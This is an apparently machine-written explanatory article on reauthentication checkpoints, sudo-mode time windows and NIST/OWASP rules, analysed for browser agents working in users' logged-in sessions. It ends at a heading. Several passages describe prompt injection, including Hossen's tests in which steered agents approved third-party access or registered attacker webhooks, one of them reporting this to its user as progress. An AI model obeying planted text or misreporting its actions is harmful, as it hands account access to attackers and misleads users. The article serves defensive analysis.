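# Step-up reauthentication and sudo modes: privilege tiers within a web session

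## What a session allows and what a checkpoint adds

Websites that hold anything valuable often ask users to prove their identity again after they log in. For example, when a user tries to change the account's email address or send a large payment, the site may ask for the password again or for a code from a phone. A checkpoint is any point in a logged-in session where the site requires something more before it carries out an action, and a gated action is one that requires passing a checkpoint. Most of what a user can do in an account is not gated.

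Developers designed these checkpoints mainly to stop people who get hold of a browser where somebody else is logged in. Users now also deliberately give access to their logged-in browsers to browser agents, which are AI systems that read pages, click and type on their behalf. How much a checkpoint limits an agent depends on how the checkpoint works and on what the login already allows.

### From login to session

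When a login succeeds, the server generates a long random string, stores it with the user's account and sends it to the browser in a small record called a cookie. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request to that site, and the server looks up the string to identify the user. The session is the period in which this works. *Session Management*, part of the login guidelines that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies, requires at least 64 bits for the string. It accepts cookies as short-term secrets but says they "are not authenticators". A cookie is evidence that someone logged in earlier, not of who is at the keyboard now. NIST rejects asking for the password at every click because people would find workarounds.

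The browser sends the same cookie with a request to open a message and a request to delete the account, although the two requests go to different addresses on the server. Barth (2011) calls this ambient authority in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, the internet standard for cookies. The web address designates the action and the cookie supplies the permission, but nothing ties the two together. Unless the site's developers added a checkpoint, the server therefore deletes the account on the same evidence it needed to show the message.

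A well-built site adds a hidden value to the deletion form to show that the request came from the site's own page. This guards against cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile site makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site where the visitor is logged in. But the browser sends the value with the form no matter who or what submits it. An agent opens the form and presses the button itself, as Hossen (2026) points out in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, so the defence cannot separate the agent's request from the user's. Device-bound session credentials, an emerging specification under which the browser proves that it holds a key instead of presenting a string, don't help either. They hinder a thief who copies the cookie to another machine, but the agent is working in the browser that holds the key.

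### Authentication, authorization and their repeats

Authentication establishes who a user is. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton et al., 2025) defines it as proof that someone controls the password, key or device that belongs to an account, which people usually give by typing a password at a login page. Authorization determines what that user may do. For example, a server can authenticate two colleagues in the same way, then let one edit a shared document and the other only read it.

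Reauthentication requires a user who is already logged in to prove their identity again. The *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, a guide for developers from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gives the example of someone who forgets to log out of a public computer. The next person to use the computer opens the form for changing the password. If the form requires the current password, a stranger who doesn't know it can't set a new one.

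Step-up authentication raises the session's level of assurance. Under the NIST rules, a session can't have a higher level than the login that started it, so a user who logged in with only a password must add a second factor, such as a code from a device, before doing anything that requires two. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) gives the example of a shop that wants stronger proof once a purchase passes a threshold. The protocol is for programs that call a service with an access token, a credential the program obtains with the user's approval. The service refuses the request and states which login methods it would accept, or how many seconds may have passed since the user last actively logged in. The program sends the user back to log in on those terms, then tries the request again.

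Strength and recency are separate requirements in this scheme. A hardware key used yesterday can fail a recency test that a password typed four seconds ago would pass. Bertocci and Campbell also caution that "step up" is a metaphor and doesn't imply an absolute ranking of authentication methods. A level is whatever the service will accept for a given request.

Authorization alone does little to separate a user's harmless actions from the same user's dangerous ones. A project's owner is authorized to delete the project even while only reading a bug report. In this sense, checkpoints are the web's only privilege tiers within a session. Roles, delegated accounts and scoped API tokens (credentials that let a program do only certain things) can be strict, but they separate accounts and programs from each other and don't create different levels of privilege within one ordinary session.

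### Four questions to ask of a checkpoint

Checkpoints that look alike on the screen can differ a lot in what they protect. Four questions bring the differences out:

1. What triggers it? It may be a fixed list of actions, the passing of time, or a score of how suspicious the request looks.
2. What proof does it demand?
3. How long, or how widely, does the approval count?
4. Is the approval tied to the details of the action?

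Changing an account's email address is a useful test case because many sites send password-reset links to that address, so whoever changes it can often take over the account. GitHub's help page *Sudo mode* answers the first three questions explicitly and implies an answer to the fourth.

GitHub's checkpoint applies to a long list of actions, including changing an email address, deleting the account, and adding an SSH key (a credential for connecting to the site's code storage). As proof of identity, GitHub accepts the password, a passkey, a security key, a code from an authenticator app, or a confirmation in its mobile app, where the user types in the numbers shown on the website. People who log in through another company's account can use a code sent by email. GitHub doesn't accept codes sent by text message.

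Any one of these opens sudo mode, which lets the user carry out sensitive actions for two hours without another prompt. Each sensitive action restarts the two-hour period. Nothing in the procedure refers to the new email address, so someone who types a password at ten o'clock to add an SSH key can also change the account's email to any address at eleven.

A stricter site could ask for the current password on the email form itself, which would follow OWASP's advice to require current credentials before such a change. The trigger and the proof would be much the same, but the approval would cover only one submission. It still wouldn't be tied to the new address, because the password is the same whatever address is submitted with it. If something changed the address before the form was sent, the site would still accept the password. To prevent this, the site would have to require an approval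 computed from the new address, roughly as some banks do with the amount and recipient of a transfer.

### Where the agent sits

The same checkpoint can stop one agent and barely slow another, depending on which secrets, devices and channels each can read or operate without the person's help.

Some agents work inside the user's own browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes an extension that reads pages, clicks, types and fills out forms "using your existing logins". The agent can therefore reach every site where the user has a live session, often including the mailbox where other sites send login codes. Hossen cites a public disclosure in which a browser's agent was asked to summarize a web page, and a comment on the page led it to read a one-time password in the user's mailbox and post it back. These agents normally cannot reach anything outside the browser.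 Users of the Chrome extension need Anthropic's desktop app to work with files or other programs, and according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser cannot access other apps or the file system. Atlas also has a logged-out mode, in which the agent uses no existing cookies and so cannot use the user's sessions, which removes most of its usefulness for account work.

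Other agents use a remote browser with its own logged-in session. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that ignores the accounts already signed in on the user's device, so the user signs in to each site separately. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that the password goes through a secure form directly to the remote browser, where the model does not see it. The agent can't reach the user's local tabs, cookies or saved passwords, but it can use the new session. That session remains after the sign-in, as the technology site Notebookcheck observed, and may stay active for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. The agent reaches fewer sites than it would in the user's own browser, but on each of them it can do anything that doesn't require further proof of identity.

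An agent may also control the whole desktop, seeing the screen and using the mouse and keyboard in every program. It can then open nearly anything the user could open at the unlocked machine, including files, the mail program, every browser profile and an unlocked password manager. It still can't reach the user's phone, but it can read any phone messages that also appear on the computer.

Real products don't always fit a single position. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser that runs on the user's own machine but does not use the user's Chrome profile, so in terms of sessions it resembles the remote browser. A task can also change positions partway through. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, a user can have the agent collect invoices in the browser and then continue the job in the desktop app, with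 files from the computer.

Agents may also pause on their own. Anthropic says *Claude in Chrome* will wait for the user before making a purchase or doing anything irreversible. The website doesn't control that pause, so a site that wants to be sure of a second proof of identity has to ask for it itself.

### Obedience, error and prompt injection

An agent that changes an email address may be doing what its user asked, may have misread the task, or may have been steered by someone else. This steering is typically done through prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly treats text in a page or message as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for draft replies to some emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the others to an attacker. In all three cases, the server receives the same request with the same cookie. A checkpoint mostly just delays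 an agent that is doing what the user asked, but it gives the user a chance to notice if the agent has misread the task or been steered.

Hossen tested how easily agents can be steered this way by asking them to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that the export could not go ahead until someone cleared an "access review", and linked to a screen with a single button that gave an outside program access to the account. In a second scenario, the note gave a web address for the agent to register as a webhook, which would make the service send the account's billing events there from then on. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Without a defence, they completed the unauthorized action in all 73 attack runs, and one agent reported the approval to its user as progress. When the note was harmless, they did not take the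 action in any of 92 runs.

Another test comes closer to plain error. The user's task authorized access to one workspace, but the page requested access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong workspace in all five runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. Error and deception are hard to distinguish here, because the page did request access to the wrong workspace, but its note was the same as in the legitimate version of the task.

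Newer products resist attacks better, at least in their makers' tests. Anthropic reports that, without added safeguards, professional testers' attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the later Opus 5. With Anthropic's filters on, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against another model, Fable 5. These figures are consistent with Hossen's, because he repeated a few notes on different models, in an open-source framework without such filters. A low average over many attacks can also include one note that works every time.

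His test server also did not ask for a password at the moment of approval, so the 73 completed runs show what a misled agent does without a checkpoint. On GitHub, authorizing a third-party application and creating a webhook both require sudo mode, so an agent that followed the same notes there would be asked to reauthenticate unless its user had already entered sudo mode for something else.

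## Sudo mode and its time window

That exception matters because an agent that starts work during the elevated window, while sudo mode is open, meets no checkpoint. Sites differ in how long the window lasts and what extends it, but the basic design comes from the sudo command, which two programmers wrote around 1980.

### The Unix command

The Unix operating system lets many people share a machine, each with their own account. An ordinary account can't change the system's settings or read other people's private files, but the superuser account can. Administrators need its powers regularly, but if they work as the superuser all day, a mistyped command can do serious damage. Sudo lets them run one command with another account's privileges, by default the superuser's, and then carry on as themselves.

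According to the sudo project's *A Brief History of Sudo*, Bob Coggeshall and Cliff Spencer wrote the first version in the computer science department at SUNY/Buffalo. Coggeshall ran the Unix machines there, and Hackaday's *Interview Inventing the Unix Sudo Command* (2014) describes sudo as a hack that solved a problem in his work. An updated version was released over Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, in December 1985, and volunteers at the University of Colorado in Boulder then maintained the program for some years.

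Sudo normally asks for the user's own password, not the superuser's. A configuration file lists who may run which commands, so the password only has to confirm that the person at the keyboard is still the one who logged in, as when a website asks a user to reauthenticate.

After a user enters the correct password, sudo records the time. For the next five minutes by default, the user can run more sudo commands without entering the password again, and each command restarts the five minutes. The record normally applies to only one terminal, so a second terminal window requires the password again. Running "sudo -k" ends the period early.

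### GitHub's adaptation

GitHub introduced its sudo mode in May 2013 and credited the Unix command as the inspiration. Its announcement said GitHub wanted to require a password before dangerous actions, such as adding an email address or a public key, without making people type it constantly. Someone performing many of these actions would have to reauthenticate only "every few hours". GitHub's current period is two hours, compared with the Unix default of five minutes.

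In *How to exit "sudo" mode?*, a post on GitHub's community forum, the user sos4nt asked for a way to leave sudo mode manually, arguing that lifting the restriction for several hours didn't feel right when Unix allows five minutes. A GitHub employee replied that there was no way to do this and passed the request on. GitHub's current page on sudo mode doesn't describe one either. This matters more now that people let agents use their browsers, because a user who has just confirmed a password has no documented way to end sudo mode before the agent takes over. Logging out would end it, but then the agent couldn't use the account.

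### How the server decides whether to ask

The check is simple enough that developers can add it to most web applications. In a typical design, it works as follows:

1. A request arrives with a session cookie, and the server looks up the session.
2. The server checks whether the developers marked the requested action as gated. If they didn't, it carries out the action.
3. If the action is gated, the server reads the time of the last proof from the session and works out how long ago that was.
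4. If the proof is recent enough, the server carries out the action. If it is too old, or there is none, the server shows a prompt.
5. Once the user gives a valid proof, the server stores the new time and carries out the action.

A site also has to decide whether logging in counts as the proof of identity needed for sudo mode. If it does, every new session starts in sudo mode, including one that a user has just signed in to in a remote browser for an agent.

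Redmine, an open-source project management application, works similarly. *Require password re-entry for sensitive actions*, the feature request that introduced its sudo mode, explains that developers use a simple declaration in the code to mark actions that require a password. After the user enters the password, Redmine performs the original action and keeps sudo mode open for at least 15 minutes. Each further action of this kind resets the 15 minutes, so an administrator can finish a batch of work without interruption. The request compares this behaviour to Unix sudo.

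Redmine therefore has a rolling window, as do GitHub and Unix. A fixed window starts at the proof, and later actions don't extend it. Laravel, a PHP web framework, uses a fixed window for password confirmation, with a default of three hours.

Fixed and rolling windows differ by a single line of code. Let *W* be the time limit, *p* the time the user gave the proof, and *a* the time of the most recent gated action. The server requires new proof after *p* + *W* with a fixed window, or after *a* + *W* with a rolling one. If a user carries out *n* further gated actions, each just before the rolling window would have closed, a single proof lasts for almost (*n* + 1) × *W*. With GitHub's two-hour limit, three such actions make one password entry last nearly eight hours.

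An absolute cap would end sudo mode a fixed time after the user last authenticated, even if they kept performing gated actions. The server would have to store the times of the last authentication and the last gated action, and ask again when either was too old, for example four hours after the password or two hours after the last gated action. A server that overwrites the authentication time with the time of each action can't enforce this cap, because it no longer has the time to measure from. GitHub's page on sudo mode mentions no cap.

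The defaults lead to quite different results for an agent. In the table, a user confirms a password at 9:00, takes no other gated action, and hands the session over to an agent at 9:30.

| System | Default window | What restarts it | At 9:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix sudo | 5 minutes | Each sudo command | Closed since 9:05 |
| Redmine | 15 minutes | Each gated action | Closed since 9:15 |
| GitHub | 2 hours | Each gated action | Open until 11:00, or later if the agent uses it |
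| Laravel | 3 hours | Only a new confirmation | Open until 12:00 |

A short window helps here only because half an hour passed before the agent started. If the user had confirmed at 9:29, all four would have been open.

The time window also protects a session only if sudo mode is on, and Redmine left it off by default. In *Enable sudo mode by default* (2026), Go Maeda pointed out that the setting didn't appear in the administration pages, so administrators were unlikely to discover it unless they read an example configuration file. Maeda argued that secure defaults had become more important and that many users already knew this kind of password prompt from GitHub. The project accepted the change, although an administrator can still turn sudo mode off with one line of configuration. On an installation that keeps the old default, an agent in an administrator's session can delete a project or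 create a user without entering the administrator's password.

### What GitHub's window opens

GitHub's documentation describes the gated actions as ones that "can affect access to accounts and resources". The list it gives is not exhaustive, but it is much longer than the two examples in the 2013 announcement:

- **Account:** deleting the account, changing an email address, adding an SSH key, and authorizing a third-party application.
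- **Developer settings:** creating personal access tokens, which let a program act for the user, revoking all tokens, generating or removing a client secret (an application's own password), and transferring an OAuth app to another owner.
- **Webhooks:** creating, viewing, editing or deleting them, and viewing or resending their deliveries.
- **Organization membership:** sending or editing invitations, adding members directly, adding people to teams, and changing team roles.
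- **Organization security:** changing whether members must use two-factor authentication, along with other security settings.
- **Enterprise settings:** creating organizations, and changing how applications are treated under a list of permitted network addresses.
- **Rulesets:** creating and modifying the rules that limit, for example, who can push code to a branch.
- **Recovery codes:** viewing, downloading, printing or regenerating the codes that let a user log in after losing a second factor.

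GitHub gives a shorter list of four examples for the edition that companies run on their own servers: changing an email address, authorizing a third-party application, adding an SSH key, and creating an access token or application. It calls these actions sensitive because each could allow a new person or system into the account. Most of the longer list fits this reason too. For instance, an invitation lets a person into an organization, and a recovery code can help someone log in later. Deleting the account doesn't fit, since it lets nobody in, but it is hard to undo.

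The list also includes actions that only display information. Anyone who sees a recovery code can copy it, and a webhook's delivery history can contain private data from the repository. GitHub therefore asks for proof of identity before it displays these pages, which is sensible protection against a stranger at an unattended computer. But reading them can also keep the sudo window open.

GitHub accepts a password alone to open the sudo window, even on an account that uses a second factor at login. An agent that knows the password can therefore open the window even if the user has set up a security key. GitHub doesn't accept text messages for sudo mode, so if they are a user's only second factor, it asks for the password instead. GitHub's sudo mode is reauthentication and usually not step-up authentication, because the proof it accepts can be weaker than the original login.

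### A confirmation at nine o'clock

Suppose a developer adds an SSH key to her GitHub account at 9:00 and types her password when GitHub asks for it. At 9:30, she asks an agent in the same browser to find out why a webhook has stopped working.

The agent opens the webhook's page and reads the recent deliveries. Viewing them is a gated action, but the window is open, so GitHub shows no prompt and moves the closing time from 11:00 to 11:30. The agent finds an out-of-date web address and, after some unrelated work, corrects it at 11:10. A fixed two-hour window would have closed by then, and GitHub would have asked for a proof. Because the window is rolling, the correction goes through without a prompt and moves the closing time to 13:10. If the agent checks at 13:00 that the webhook works, the window stays open until 15:00, six hours after the only password entry of the day.

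None of this is misuse, and the developer may be glad to avoid an interruption. But the password she typed to add an SSH key also lets the agent authorize an outside application or add a stranger to her organization, as far as her role permits.

Prompt injection is a realistic danger in this example because webhook deliveries can contain text that strangers wrote, such as a comment on a public project. The agent reads that text while the window is open, and reading it may also have restarted the two-hour window.

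The time limit restricts when someone can create or see these credentials, but not how long the credentials give access. An access token or SSH key that the agent creates at 11:20 still works at 16:00, when GitHub would ask for a password again. A copied recovery code works until somebody uses or replaces it. An attacker who needs only one token may therefore do as well with a five-minute window as with a two-hour one.

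If the agent used a remote browser, the developer's confirmation at 9:00 in her own browser wouldn't open a window in the agent's separate session, because GitHub puts a particular session into sudo mode, not the whole account. The agent would have to pass the prompt itself or ask her to do it.

A user can also open the window in the middle of an agent's task. If the developer hadn't confirmed anything at 9:00, GitHub would have stopped the agent at 9:30 and asked for proof of identity. She might well have typed her password because the agent was only trying to view a webhook. She would have meant to approve one page view, but GitHub would have allowed all the gated actions for two hours. She therefore gets only one chance to notice a problem, at the first gated action, which may be less harmful than the ones that follow.

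### Accounts that GitHub cannot ask

Some users never see the prompt. GitHub's *About Enterprise Managed Users* describes accounts that a company creates and controls through its own identity provider, the service employees use to log in to their work applications. GitHub stores no password or second factor for these accounts, so it has nothing to check at a sudo prompt. It lets managed users perform the gated actions without reauthenticating, rather than blocking those actions.

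GitHub closed a small part of this gap in August 2023. Each company with managed users also has an administrator account, whose name ends in "_admin" and whose credentials are on GitHub. According to GitHub's *Sudo mode now applies to the administrator account*, this account had also been exempt, but its user must now provide a password or second factor before sensitive actions. Ordinary managed accounts remained exempt, so an agent in an employee's managed account can create an access token without being prompted to reauthenticate, while an agent in a hobbyist's personal account would at least sometimes be prompted.

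Companies can limit how long a managed user's login lasts. For companies that connect through OpenID Connect, a protocol for passing logins between services, GitHub's *Configuring OIDC for Enterprise Managed Users* gives a default of one hour before the user must reauthenticate with the identity provider. This limit depends only on time, so an agent that starts ten minutes after a login has fifty minutes in which sensitive actions need no more proof than harmless ones.

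GitHub is also testing a checkpoint called Proof of Presence. When a user tries to carry out a protected action, GitHub sends them to their company's identity provider to reauthenticate, including with any second factor the company requires, before they can complete the action. Because the provider checks the user's credentials, GitHub doesn't need a password of its own. Needing one was the obstacle with managed accounts. The feature is in public preview and works only with Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID.

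How much Proof of Presence would limit the agent in the example depends on whether it applies to each action or opens a time window, and GitHub's page on sudo mode doesn't make this clear. The page says that the user must reauthenticate "before the action can proceed", which suggests a separate check for each action. But it also describes Proof of Presence as an extension of sudo mode, so one approval might open a window like the ordinary one. If GitHub checks every action, the developer has to approve the agent's webhook change separately from her SSH key. But if one approval opens a window, the agent at 9:30 is in the same position as before, although the proof at 9:00 may have been stronger.

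Despite its name, the procedure also doesn't guarantee that a person is present. That depends on what the company's identity provider asks for. If the provider accepts a password that the agent can access, the agent can complete the check alone.

### Two accounts on Unix and one on the web

GitHub took the prompt and the time limit from Unix, but not the separation between accounts. On Unix, an ordinary account doesn't have permission to change the system's settings. If an administrator forgets to configure sudo for a user, the operating system blocks that user's attempts to change them. On GitHub, the developer's account always has permission to delete itself, and sudo mode only requires reauthentication first. If GitHub's programmers forgot to add that requirement to an action, the server would carry out the action without it.

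A plugin for the website software WordPress, also called Sudo, makes this explicit. New Local Media's *Sudo* describes the plugin as adding "no role escalation, no new permissions". It requires all users, including administrators, to reauthenticate before risky actions such as activating a plugin or deleting a user. It asks for a password, then for a code if the user has set up a second factor. The site's owner chooses how long the window lasts, and a countdown in the toolbar shows the time left, so a user can at least see that the window is open before starting an agent. The plugin is a small project, with 42 stars on GitHub in April 2026, so it is weak evidence of what most WordPress sites do.

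The plugin's settings show how much work it can take to require reauthentication before a user uses a permission they already have. A WordPress user can often perform the same action through the administration pages, several APIs, or a command line, and WordPress can also run tasks on a schedule. The plugin has policies for each of these routes. A developer who protected only the administration pages would leave the others open, because the account has the same permissions on all of them. On Unix, by contrast, the operating system checks permissions no matter which program attempts the action.

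On Unix, even during the five minutes, a command runs with ordinary privileges unless the user types "sudo" in front of it. An agent that misunderstood a task would have to add that word to do damage as the superuser. On GitHub, a click on a gated button during the window looks like any other click, so the agent may not know that it is relying on an earlier confirmation.

On Unix, sudo's record of a password entry usually applies to one terminal, while browser tabs on the same site share a session cookie. If the developer types her password in one tab, an agent working in another tab also gets elevated access until the time window ends. An agent in a second Unix terminal would normally have to enter the password, although a program she started in the first terminal could use her confirmation. A website could similarly tie the time window to a single tab, for example with a secret that the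 other tabs don't have. This would stop an agent that stayed in its own tab, but not one that could operate the tab where she typed the password.

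## What the standards ask of sites

Websites mostly decide for themselves which actions require users to confirm their identity again and how long that confirmation lasts. Several public documents offer guidance, the most detailed being NIST's login guidelines. US federal agencies must follow these guidelines, except for national security systems. The guidelines are voluntary for everyone else, so an online shop has to do what NIST says a site "shall" do only if it wants to claim that it follows them.

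### Three levels of assurance

Temoshok and colleagues sort logins into three authentication assurance levels (AALs) by how hard they are to defeat. They use the word authenticator for anything a user logs in with, such as a password, an app that generates codes, or a security key.

- AAL1 requires one factor, for example a password.
- AAL2 requires two different factors, for example a password and a code from an app.
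- AAL3 requires two factors, including a cryptographic key that nobody can copy out of its hardware and that doesn't work on a fake site.

Federal agencies must use at least AAL2 when they make personal information available online. AAL3 also requires "authentication intent" at each login, meaning the user must respond explicitly, for instance by pressing a button on a security key.

The levels measure resistance to theft. Temoshok and colleagues state that the levels don't protect against users who willingly disclose their secrets, and that very few technical controls can detect such disclosure. A site can therefore follow every rule and still accept a password that a user gave to an agent.

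### Adding an authenticator

NIST does set detailed rules for one kind of action, adding a new authenticator to an existing account. If a prompt injection leads an agent to add an attacker's passkey, the passkey remains after the session ends, as an SSH key does on GitHub.

Before adding a new authenticator, the site must require the user to authenticate at the lower of two levels: the highest level the account can currently reach, and the highest level at which the new authenticator will be used.

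| The account has | The user adds | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| A password (AAL1) | A passkey for use at AAL2 | AAL1 |
| A password and a code app (AAL2) | A passkey for use at AAL2 | AAL2 |
| A password and a code app (AAL2) | A hardware key for use at AAL3 | AAL2 |
| A hardware key with a PIN (AAL3) | A passkey for use at AAL2 | AAL2 |

Someone who knows only the password can't add a passkey to an account that also has an authenticator app. If the account has only a password, the site can't require anything stronger.

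The rule sets an assurance level but no time limit. A session normally keeps the level of the login that started it, so a site could read the rule as letting an existing AAL2 session, including one an agent is using, add a passkey without a new prompt.

If the new authenticator is on a different device from the logged-in browser, the site issues a binding code that the user transfers between devices. The code works once and expires within ten minutes. Temoshok and colleagues warn that an attacker may trick a user into handing over such a code. An agent in the logged-in browser could make the same mistake by requesting a code and posting it where the attacker can read it.

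The procedure also works in reverse, with the new device getting the code and the user entering it in the logged-in browser. In that case, an attacker could get a code for their own device, put it on a web page, and try to persuade the agent to enter it.

After adding an authenticator to an account, the site must notify the user by a route independent of that transaction. Sites have to support at least two notification addresses per account, such as an email address and a phone number, and usually have to send the notice to all of them except postal addresses. The message must explain what to do if the recipient didn't make the change.

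Email isn't very independent of an agent that can open the user's mailbox, because the agent could archive the warning before the user sees it. A text message is more likely to reach the user, unless it also appears on a computer the agent controls. Both notices arrive after the change, so they can shorten the attacker's access but not prevent it.

### Sakimura's objection

In December 2025, Nat Sakimura, who co-wrote the login protocol OpenID Connect, objected to the rule on adding authenticators. *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance* describes an attacker who uses a stolen password to open an AAL1 session, adds their own AAL2 authenticator to the victim's account, and from then on logs in at AAL2. Other services that rely on this login treat the attacker as strongly authenticated, although the AAL2 authenticator was added using only a stolen password.

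An AAL1 session can add AAL2 and AAL3 authenticators only if the account can't reach a higher level, so Sakimura states the problem too broadly when he writes that an AAL1 session can add them. An attacker with a leaked password can add a passkey to an account that has only a password, but if the account also uses a code app, the attacker must first log in at AAL2.

Similarly, anyone who controls an AAL2 session on the account with the code app, including a misled agent, may be able to add a hardware key that counts as AAL3.

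Sakimura proposes that the site do one of three things:

1. Require authentication at the new authenticator's level or higher.
2. Record the new authenticator at the level of the current session, even if it is capable of more.
3. Repeat identity proofing, the process of checking evidence of who the person is, at a matching level.

Each of these options has a problem when the account has only a password. Requiring the higher level would stop the attacker but also the owner, who can't log in at AAL2 until they add an authenticator that allows it. Recording the passkey at AAL1 would keep other services from overestimating the login's assurance level, but the attacker could still use the passkey to get back in. Repeating identity proofing could distinguish the owner from the attacker, but under NIST's rules, accounts that can't go beyond AAL1 haven't had identity proofing, so the site has no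 verified identity to compare with.

NIST may have chosen the lower of the two levels because it is difficult to let owners add their first strong authenticator. But another passage in the same guidelines supports Sakimura. Temoshok and colleagues call it essential that nobody can use one factor to obtain an authenticator of a different factor, such as by using a password to get a new list of one-time codes. The passage is in a section that explains the rules without adding requirements, so a site can let someone use a password to add a passkey and still comply.

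Sakimura concedes that notification "partly addresses" the problem. Notices help less if the attacker can change where they go. NIST recommends letting users update their notification addresses at AAL1 if the account has no higher level. An attacker with the password could therefore replace the address before adding the passkey. NIST gives new authenticators and account recovery as examples of events that require a notice, but doesn't mention changes of notification address.

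The objection probably matters more for commercial sites than for federal ones, because agencies must already use AAL2 for personal information, while many ordinary accounts at shops and forums have only a password.

### Reauthentication by the clock

NIST's section on reauthentication concerns the age of a session, not what the user does in it. Reauthentication is meant to confirm that the user hasn't walked away without logging out. The section uses an overall timeout, which runs from the last authentication, and an inactivity timeout, which runs from the last activity in the session.

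| Level | Overall timeout | Inactivity timeout |
|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | 30 days | Optional |
| AAL2 | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| AAL3 | 12 hours | 15 minutes |

Sites must set an overall limit at every level, but only the 12 hours at AAL3 is a fixed maximum. The other figures are recommendations. When either timeout expires, the site must end the session.

Reauthentication restarts both timeouts, but activity restarts only the inactivity timeout. An agent that loads a page every few minutes can therefore keep an AAL2 session open all day with no user present. If the session is inactive for an hour, the site may let the user resume it with just a password and the existing session cookie. An agent that knows the password could then resume a session that originally required two factors.

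Like the login limit for GitHub's managed accounts, these timeouts do little to protect a particular action. If a user logs in at 9:00 to a site that follows the AAL2 recommendations, an agent can change the account's email address at 9:10 without a prompt, whereas a checkpoint triggered by that change would require the user to reauthenticate. At 9:00 the next morning, the site must ask for a new login even if the user only wants to read a message.

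NIST also allows step-up authentication, but the section on reauthentication contains no list of actions that should trigger it.

### OWASP's requirements for actions

OWASP does require checkpoints before particular actions in its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of requirements that developers and testers can check an application against. The requirements have three cumulative levels, which are unrelated to NIST's AALs. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* describes level 1 as a minimum for any web application and level 2 as suitable for most business applications that handle sensitive data. Level 3 is for areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

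Version 5.0 of OWASP's standard covers checkpoints in *V7*, its chapter on session management. Requirement 7.5.1, at level 2, requires full reauthentication before a user can change sensitive account details that may affect authentication. These include email addresses, phone numbers, multi-factor authentication settings, and other information used in account recovery. Requirement 7.5.3, at level 3, requires at least one further factor or a secondary verification before highly sensitive transactions or operations.

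Under level 2 of OWASP's standard, a shop must ask for full reauthentication before a customer changes their email address, but it can process a large order without asking for anything. One justification is that someone who controls the email address may be able to take over the whole account, while a fraudulent order is a single loss.

OWASP wrote these requirements to limit the damage when somebody hijacks or misuses a live session. Its example is malicious content that runs in a victim's browser and uses their session. An agent that follows instructions on a hostile page uses its user's session in much the same way, so the requirements apply to it unchanged.

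OWASP's requirements also close the gap in NIST's rule for authenticators, at least at level 2. Adding a passkey changes the settings for multi-factor authentication, so an existing session of any level isn't enough. But OWASP doesn't specify how recent the reauthentication must be, so the owner of a site with sudo mode could argue that a confirmation from two hours ago counts.

OWASP Cornucopia's *Defenses Against Session Management Exploits*, part of a card game that helps developers find security requirements, reproduces the rule from the previous version, 4.0.3. That rule covered all sensitive transactions and account changes at all three levels, but a site could satisfy it with a "full, valid login session" instead of reauthentication. An agent in a logged-in browser already has such a session. Version 5.0 removes this alternative, but a site that aims only for level 1 no longer needs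 either checkpoint.

Even at level 1, a site must also issue a new session token and cancel the old one when a user reauthenticates. Like device-bound session credentials, this hinders a thief who copied the cookie, but not an agent in the user's browser, which receives the new token.

### Asking an identity provider for a fresh login

Many sites leave logins to an identity provider such as Google, so they can't reauthenticate users themselves. With OpenID Connect, the site sends the browser to the provider, which authenticates the user and returns an ID token, a signed record of the login.

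The user then has two sessions, one with the site and one with the provider. If the site sends the browser back for another login, the provider may still recognize the user and return a new token without asking for anything. An agent could get through this reauthentication by following a few redirects. Temoshok and colleagues point out the problem and make the site responsible for deciding whether the login meets its requirements.

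OpenID Connect gives a site two ways to request reauthentication. The site can set the prompt parameter to "login", which asks the provider to authenticate the user again, however recently they last logged in. It can also set max_age, the number of seconds since the user last actively logged in after which the provider should authenticate them again.

When a site sends max_age, the provider must include auth_time, the time of the last login, in the ID token. The prompt parameter alone doesn't guarantee this. The difference matters because the request travels through the browser, where someone could remove either parameter. If the site wants a login from the last five minutes and receives a token at 9:30 with an auth_time of 9:00, it can refuse the action because the login is too old.

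### The challenge and the retry

The step-up protocol by Bertocci and Campbell, also known as RFC 9470, uses max_age too. Suppose a user logs in to a bookkeeping application at 9:00 and later tries to change the bank account that receives customers' payments. The payment service wants a login from the last 300 seconds. The exchange works as follows:

1. At 9:30, the application sends the change to the payment service with its access token.
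2. The service finds that the login is 1,800 seconds old. It refuses the request with the HTTP status 401, the error code `insufficient_user_authentication` and a max_age of 300.
3. The application sends the user's browser to the authorization server, which issues the access tokens, and passes on the max_age.
4. The user responds to a login prompt at 9:31, and the authorization server issues a new token with that time as its auth_time.
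5. The application sends the change again with the new token.
6. The service checks the token and changes the bank account.

If the service requires a particular kind of login, it lists the acceptable kinds in order of preference in a parameter called acr_values, and the new token records which kind the user completed. If the authorization server can't provide any of them, it should return an error. Otherwise, the application could keep getting tokens that the service would reject.

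Applications often renew access tokens in the background. Renewal doesn't change the auth_time, so it can't make an old login look recent, but the service still has to check the auth_time. At level 2 of the ASVS, OWASP requires services that need a certain strength, method or recency of authentication to verify that the token meets those requirements.

In effect, max_age creates a fixed window. In the example, the new token works until 9:36 for any other request with the same limit, including a second change of bank account. Bertocci and Campbell use a max_age of five seconds in one of their examples, which leaves a person little time to do anything else, but software can send several requests in that time.

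The login prompt in step 4 may appear in the browser the agent is using, so the agent may be able to answer it, as with GitHub's Proof of Presence.

### The list each site has to write

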